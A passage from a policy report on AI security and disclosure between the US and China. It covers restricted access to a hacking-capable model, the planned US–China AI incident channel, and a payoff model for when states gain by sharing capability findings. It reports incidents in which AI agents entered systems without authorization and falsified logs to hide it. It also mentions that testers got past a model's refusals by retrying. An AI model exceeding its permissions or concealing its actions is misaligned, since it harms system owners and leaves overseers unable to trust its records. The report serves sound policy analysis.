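Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that access to future models depend on how powerful and risky they are. This is close to what Anthropic did in April. Beijing may therefore object less to restricted access than to an American company, or the American government, deciding who qualifies.

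Chinese developers continued to build competing models, and by August Moonshot AI had released one that reportedly rivaled some of the best American systems. The US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry later rejected American accusations that Chinese developers were copying US models. Chinese officials also talked with Alibaba and other companies about how to reduce the risks from the companies' own models.

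### A proposal for public criteria

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for "Responsible Advanced Access", under which individual developers would no longer decide who gets early access. The proposal argues that no single company knows what software every critical industry uses, so a developer that chooses partners privately may leave whole industries unprotected. Secret choices can also give some companies an advantage over their competitors, and excluded companies cannot tell whether they were left out because of risk or because they lacked connections.

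The paper compares this with vulnerability disclosure before it had common rules. It calls for public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order access widens, who coordinates the process, and who defines the rules. Developers would still keep the technical details secret.

All four authors work at Comcast, an American telecommunications company that could benefit from rules favoring infrastructure operators. Their argument does not depend on this interest, however, and Anthropic partly agrees with them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. It has since answered some of the five questions through its security requirements, application process and estimates of how many people an attack could affect, but it still makes the choices itself.

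Aspen Digital's proposal would do less for foreign companies. It would give access to organizations whose failure would endanger national security, the economy or public safety, but the coordinating bodies it suggests are American, and it presents speed as necessary to stay ahead of China. Its phased access has no date by which everyone must be able to use the model, whereas under ordinary coordinated disclosure a company outside the embargo eventually receives the same information as everyone else.

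### Protection for everyone or a lead for some

The best argument for restricted access is that much of the world uses the same software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The patch protects customers in Shanghai as well as Seattle. Releasing the model to everyone would have given criminals the same tool, and Anthropic stated in May that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

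But Glasswing's members could also search software that nobody else uses, such as a bank's own payment system. Repairing such a system protects its owner and customers, while a foreign competitor has to wait for access or use a weaker model. A government with access may also find flaws in other countries' systems. Anthropic has not presented the program as neutral between countries. Its announcement called for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* quotes an interview in which Amodei spoke of using the technology to defend Taiwan.

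The slow repairs strengthen the second argument. Open-source patches help everyone, but maintainers had released relatively few by November, while companies with access and enough engineers had fixed many more flaws in their own systems. Non-members also benefit, because fixes to widely sold products such as Microsoft's reach foreign customers. But on the evidence so far, members have probably gained more than everyone else.

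Their lead may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and in November, Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find Java4Shell. But OpenAI also limited that model to approved clients, so foreign defenders did not automatically gain access when a second American company developed the capability.

Anthropic could reduce the imbalance without giving China the model by scanning Chinese open-source software and reporting any flaws to the developers. Developers covered by China's 2021 rule would have to report those flaws to the ministry within two days. This would help protect Chinese users, but it might also alert a rival state to unpatched flaws in software that people in other countries use.

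## The US–China channel for AI incidents

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the American and Chinese governments had no dedicated channel for warning each other about AI. On 25 September they agreed to create one, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel is for AI incidents, in which a system has caused harm or acted without authorization. Alarm over a test result helped bring the channel about, but it does not formally cover test results.

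### From Geneva to Washington

The idea of a channel goes back to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where President Xi Jinping appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Delegations met in Geneva in 2024 to pursue it. Four participants told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They might be just as suspicious of a capability finding, and take an American warning that a certain kind of model is dangerous as a request not to build one.

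The two governments did agree in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed both governments. In May, shortly before Trump's state visit to China, officials told the Los Angeles Times that quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line had begun. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they see AI as a race with one winner. An emergency line was probably easier for them to accept because it did not require anyone to slow AI development.

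The details of the channel came out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during economic consultations just before the September summit. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the channel at those meetings. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Putting trade officials in charge is risky because either side could threaten to suspend the channel in a dispute over tariffs or chips. But Bessent's department has some experience with the subject, since it also helps run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

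### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published the American text in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council released its own version a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
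| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble later because many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. Officials who draft detailed rules would have to make clear that the channel also covers today's AI agents.

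The two versions share a larger weakness, which is that neither defines an incident or obliges anyone to report one.

### What November added

Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. But he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. China's public summary of the agreement had not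 mentioned testing, so the exchange on testing may have been an American hope rather than something both sides had settled.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people must be involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about their content, timing or application.

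The promised round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, gave its date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the two sides met on the 27th or settled anything.

### What the channel lacks

In CVD, finders generally know what to report and where to send it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements about the US–China channel did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

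Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said the leaders themselves should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

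Triolo's threshold would catch problems early, but it could produce many notices as companies run more agents. Chan's would produce few notices, some of them only after the damage was done. The two governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff handling intrusions and political leaders handling disasters. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff with either threshold, perhaps at the countries' AI safety institutes or at new regulators.

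He also argues that each government must require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two governments agree on a threshold. The evidence of an incident is usually in a company's logs. If an American company does not report an intrusion into a Chinese network, Washington has nothing to pass on to Beijing, even if it has promised to share. China already requires reports of some cybersecurity incidents within hours. The American executive order of June 2026 relies on developers' cooperation and concerns testing before release, so it does not require these reports.

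The governments could start without such rules by discussing incidents that are already public, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the site during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Discussing past cases would help officials agree on a threshold. But Triolo is right that a channel limited to public news cannot warn anyone. The case for a domestic duty is strongest where only the company knows what happened.

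A duty to report to one's own government carries the same risk as China's 2021 rule, because an intelligence service might learn how an AI agent broke into a foreign network before the network's owner does. A brief notice like the EU's 24-hour early warning would be safer than a full technical report.

VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US–China relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both countries reluctant to cooperate. He still sees some value in talking as a way to understand the risks and build confidence.

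Events in November mostly fit his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. After the meeting, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The analyst Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. But a working threshold and a telephone number would reduce that advantage very little. McGuire's argument is therefore a stronger objection to sharing technology or limiting development than to completing the channel the two leaders have already agreed to build.

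### Eighty-four days in Australia

A recent intrusion in Australia, a close American ally, shows that warnings can be slow even between countries that are not rivals. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to OpenAI's account in EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients.

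The agent reportedly opened the files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Vulnerability disclosure rules could help shorten both the time it took OpenAI to learn of the intrusion and the time it then took to tell the government.

| Interval | Length | Rule that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days | A published address for outside reports, which the company answers within days |
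| From the discovery to the notice | 10 to 40 days | A fixed deadline for notice, such as 24 hours in the EU or two days in China |

The second rule would have helped more. Even if OpenAI learned of the intrusion on the last day of August, a 24-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by more than a week. The European and Chinese deadlines mainly concern security problems in a maker's own products, so they might not cover an agent that enters someone else's server. But a similar deadline for AI incidents would be easy to write.

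The first rule helps only if someone in Australia notices the intrusion and can trace it to OpenAI. Otherwise the company has to find the event in its own logs, and a deadline that starts when it learns of the event doesn't require it to look. The deadline may even give a careless company a reason to look less closely, just as a duty to report test results may discourage testing. A duty to monitor agents and review their logs would address this better than any disclosure rule.

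The owner of the Medicare system had no information from OpenAI during the 84 days, so it could not use the time for repairs. Comparing that period with Project Zero's old 90-day deadline is therefore misleading.

If the agent had entered a health portal in Chengdu instead, the intrusion would have justified a notice under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, because it caused no serious harm. If OpenAI had reported it to Washington, American officials would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. At the pace the US equities process allows for vulnerabilities, this could have taken another 13 business days.

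In the meantime, Chinese defenders might discover the intrusion and know only that it came from American servers. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarized by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A quick notice would reduce this danger if it gave the time of the intrusion, the addresses involved and confirmation that the agent had stopped.

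However, Beijing might not believe the notice, because a government whose spies had been caught could also blame a runaway AI agent. A warning is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, which is another reason for a short deadline.

### Incidents and capability findings

A state can report an incident more easily than a capability finding. An incident may already have affected the other country, which may have evidence of it and may be deciding how to respond. In that case, staying silent preserves little secrecy and risks a dangerous misunderstanding. But the other country may know nothing about a capability finding, and reporting it reveals what the reporting state's own systems can do.

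In practice, incident reports can also reveal capabilities. A rival could learn a good deal about agents' abilities from a report that hundreds of them worked together to enter a protected site and then altered its logs. The sender can limit what the report reveals by describing the affected system and leaving out the model, its instructions and its tools. Chan suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and most incident notices could probably meet that standard.

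The September agreement doesn't require either country to share capability findings. The dialogue's subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to allow it, but an official could attend every meeting and discuss only general concerns. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing comes closer to sharing findings, because it would let each side learn how the other tests its models, though not the results. This would still be useful, because a Chinese institute could use a good American test for hacking ability to discover a dangerous capability in a Chinese model.

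Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of "threats related to the technology". A dangerous capability could count as a threat, but the phrase is a journalist's paraphrase, and both official texts limit the channel to incidents. Trump's "joint guardrails" might one day include capability findings, though nobody has said so. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those duties would cover capability findings if they included telling a foreign government about dangerous test results, but Abiri is suggesting a topic for future talks.

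The channel would therefore not have carried a warning about Mythos Preview. Chinese officials could read about it because Anthropic chose to publish. If another developer found a similar ability and kept it secret, the September agreement would not require either government to tell the other, even if its officials knew.

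## When a state gains by disclosing a capability finding

No agreement obliges the United States or China to tell the other about a dangerous capability, so each will probably do so only if it expects to gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, suggests that the prospects for disclosure between states are poor for software vulnerabilities. The prospects are somewhat better for capability findings, mainly because AI developers catch up with one another quickly.

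### Two states and one flaw

In 2010 the United States had just put one military command in charge of both defending and attacking networks. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, modeled what such a command would do with a zero-day. In their game, two rival states run the same software. A state that finds a flaw can either report it to the maker, which immediately repairs it for everyone, or stockpile it for a future attack. The state does not know whether its rival has already found the same flaw.

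| What happens | First finder's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One of them reports the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| The finder stockpiles it and the rival never finds it | 1 − δ | −1 − δ |
| Both find it and stockpile it | −δ | −δ |

Knowing about a flaw that the rival doesn't know about is worth 1 to a state. The harm that criminals and others do in each country while the flaw stays open is δ, a number between 0 and 1.

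A state that knows its rival always reports will stockpile. Stockpiling could give it a weapon that nobody else has, and the worst that can happen is that the rival also finds the flaw and gets it repaired, which leaves both at 0. Mutual reporting is therefore not a Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own) unless δ is 1. Two equally skilled states can both settle on stockpiling when δ is below one third. Above that, one reports and the other stockpiles. If their skills differ enough, the weaker state reports, because it is less likely to be the only one to hold a flaw.

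Rediscovery makes stockpiling less attractive. In another version of their model, Moore and colleagues set the chance that the second state finds the same flaw, r, separately from the states' skill. Solving that version for equally skilled states shows that both can settle on stockpiling as long as δ is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). If r is 0.1, roughly what Moore and colleagues considered realistic for Windows, the limit is 0.82. If r is 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.05, so at least one state reports even when the harm to the public is small.

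Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the game omits much of what real states would consider. It has only two states, attacks always succeed, nobody retaliates, and each state decides only once. Rivals that deal with each other for years could in principle reciprocate each other's disclosures, but this is difficult when neither can see what the other is withholding.

Two of the game's assumptions also fail for capability findings. A state that reports a zero-day loses a weapon once users install the patch, but a state that reports a model's hacking ability still has the model. However, no vendor can immediately fix everyone's systems, so the recipient has to prepare its own defenses, and the report may help it build a similar model.

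### A test for disclosure

The following test is a simplified illustration with invented payoffs. A state gains by disclosing a finding to a rival when

f·L > A/q + G

- L is the loss the discloser would suffer if others, such as criminals, reached the capability first and used it before defenses were ready.
- f is the share of that loss that the recipient's defenses would save the discloser.
- A is what the discloser gains from each month of secrecy.
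- q is the chance each month that someone else makes the same finding. The secret then lasts 1/q months on average, so secrecy is worth A/q in total.
- G is the cost to the discloser of what the rival learns.

Only benefits to the disclosing state count toward f. An American warning that led Chinese hospitals to isolate old machines would mainly protect Chinese patients. It would also protect Americans if it stopped a program like WannaCry from spreading across borders.

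Let A be 1 and L be 100, so that the possible loss equals 100 months of gains from secrecy.

| Case | q | G | A/q + G | When disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others rarely rediscover the finding | 0.0049 | 0 | About 205 | Never |
| Others need four months on average | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | f above 4% |
| The same, but the rival learns a lot | 0.25 | 30 | 34 | f above 34% |
| The same, but the rival learns nearly everything | 0.25 | 100 | 104 | Never |

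The first row uses the low 2017 estimate for secret zero-days, 5.7% a year. At that rate, secrecy is worth more than twice the entire loss, so the state would keep the finding secret even if disclosure could prevent the whole loss. At a monthly chance of 25%, secrecy is worth only 4, and even a small benefit from the recipient's defenses outweighs it.

A low f can keep a state from gaining by disclosure, just as a high G can. If the recipient's defenses would save the discloser only 10% of the loss, the discloser gains in the four-month case only if G is below 6.

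The quantities also affect one another. Fast rediscovery makes a secret less valuable but also gives defenders less time. If q is 0.25, the chance that nobody else has made the finding is 56% after two months and only 3% after a year. A recipient that needs a year to protect its power grid will usually finish too late, so f is small no matter how good the finished defenses would be. A warning is more useful if the recipient can act on it within weeks.

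Fast rediscovery also limits G. A rival that would reach the capability in four months anyway gains at most about four months from hearing of it, unless the report teaches it methods it can use for other things.

### How long a lead lasts

The closest published measure of q is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, which only their developers control. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model on a combined index of benchmarks. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the leading model's.

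Hacking ability may spread a little more slowly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

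The most recent figures are for general ability. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These lags only roughly estimate how long rediscovery takes. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before criminals may get the same ability without safeguards. A state's advantage over its rivals could end much sooner, when a second closed developer catches up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. A secret can also last longer than the lag, since developers may use a model for months before releasing it and never release some of their best models.

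An average score also hides differences between abilities. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels of exploit writing and was far behind the leading American models. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, so they are a poor guide to abilities in biology. A developer may also have no finding about a dangerous ability in its model because it never tested for that ability.

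However, the exact lag makes little difference in the example. A lag of three months to a year makes secrecy worth between 3 and 12, far less than the possible loss of 100. The result is more sensitive to A. A state that valued sole possession of a hacking model at 10 a month instead of 1 would lose 40 by disclosing it, even with a four-month lag.

### Three findings

The table applies the test to full reports on three findings. A, L and q are the same as in the four-month case, and f and G are guesses.

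| Finding | f | G | f·L | A/q + G | Does disclosure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak shared by many closed models | 30% | 2 | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| The same jailbreak in open-weight models | 2% | 2 | 2 | 6 | No |
| A model's ability to help with biological weapons | 40% | 60 | 40 | 64 | No |
| Agents' tendency to act outside their permission | 20% | 1 | 20 | 5 | Yes |

Someone could use a jailbreak to get weapon instructions from a Chinese company's chatbot and then use those instructions in the United States, so Americans benefit if the company blocks the jailbreak. Reporting the jailbreak to the company would reveal little about how to build a better model. But American developers should repair their own models first, because the same report shows how to attack them.

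Most of this benefit disappears if the models are open-weight, since users can remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Several of China's best models are open-weight, so telling their developers about a jailbreak would often achieve little.

A finding about biological weapons is harder to judge. A dangerous virus could spread from any country to all the others, so a Chinese DNA company that screens its orders also protects Americans. The real loss could be far larger than 100. But a full report would include the tests and the methods testers used to draw out the ability. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that such methods can directly improve a rival's models. For example, telling a model to "think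 step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A numerical test for a dangerous ability would also let anyone seeking that ability measure their progress.

The easiest case is a finding that agents exceed their permission. A state gains little by keeping this tendency secret, because it doesn't want its own agents to break into systems without orders. A rival's agents may behave the same way and enter the discloser's networks, as an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare system. A report on what triggers the behavior would help the rival's developers look for it. The rival might also use the report to lure the discloser's agents into misbehaving, so G is not quite zero.

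These results roughly fit those of Bucknall and colleagues, who compared areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate. They considered the risks that cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. They judged it easier to cooperate on methods for verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

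Capability findings mostly come from evaluations, the harder area, but some evaluations reveal much less than others. A test for biased answers reveals few secrets. A study of the danger to American power stations might require detailed knowledge of their weaknesses, and sharing that knowledge would show a rival where to attack. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of cooperating in each area, so their comparison helps estimate G but not f.

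### Telling a rival only part of a finding

Instead of a full report, a state could send only a warning that the finding exists, for example that a model can now help someone design a dangerous virus. The rival learns that the capability is possible but not how to produce it, so G might be only 3. If f is 5%, disclosure narrowly fails the test, with a benefit of 5 against a loss of 7. The test is slightly too strict here, because a state that gives no details keeps part of its advantage.

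The rival may also doubt a warning without evidence, or suspect it is a trick to slow its research. Such a warning is most useful when the recipient already knows how to respond, for example by installing patches faster.

The discloser does better by sharing only defenses. In the biological case, it could send an improved method for screening DNA orders but leave out the model's answers and the testers' prompts. If this lowers f from 40% to 30% and G from 60 to 5, the benefit is 30 and the loss is 9, so the discloser gains by disclosing. For a hacking model, the discloser could report the vulnerabilities it finds to the software's makers. Sharing defenses still reveals some information, since a screening method shows which DNA sequences the discloser is worried about.

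One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent people from detonating nuclear weapons without authorization, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. A safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer, so f was high and G was low. Drawing on this case, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cautions that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It therefore suggests that cooperation on incident reporting and risk management may be safer than technical cooperation.

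A third party could help when the recipient wants evidence that the discloser does not want to reveal. A body that both governments trusted would examine the whole finding, then tell the recipient whether it was real and how to prepare. Some of the tools for this exist in early form. Bucknall and colleagues mention test environments that keep the test data private, and audits whose results others can check. But the third party would attract spies from both sides, and a leak could reveal as much as a full report. The governments would also have to choose the third party before anyone made a finding, because negotiations could easily take longer than a four-month lead.

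### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The test covers only the effects on the discloser. A state that sees AI as a race may object to anything that helps its rival, even if the state itself also benefits. Bucknall and colleagues list this fear of losing relative advantage among the reasons a leading state might refuse to cooperate.

The test can include this fear. Let B be the loss that the recipient avoids for itself, and w the weight that the discloser gives to a rival's gain. Disclosure then pays when

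f·L − w·B > A/q + G

For the DNA screening method, f·L is 30 and the cost is 9. If B is 60, the state gains by disclosing as long as w is below 35%. A state that minds its rival's gains half as much as it values its own (w = 50%) would keep the method to itself.

The usual argument for disclosing to a rival is that rivals share many of the same dangers, so a weaker rival doesn't always make a state safer. Americans may suffer if a virus spreads from a country with poor DNA screening, or if an attack on Chinese hospitals leads Beijing to blame Washington. Rivals have cooperated against common dangers before, as when the United States and China agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

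This reply is convincing only where both countries share the danger. Suppose American testers discover that a model can break into a type of controller that only Chinese factories use. A repair would protect very few Americans, so f would be close to zero, and any concern about relative advantage would be a further reason not to disclose. The American government would probably keep the finding secret, and the Chinese government would probably do the same with a flaw that affected only American factories.
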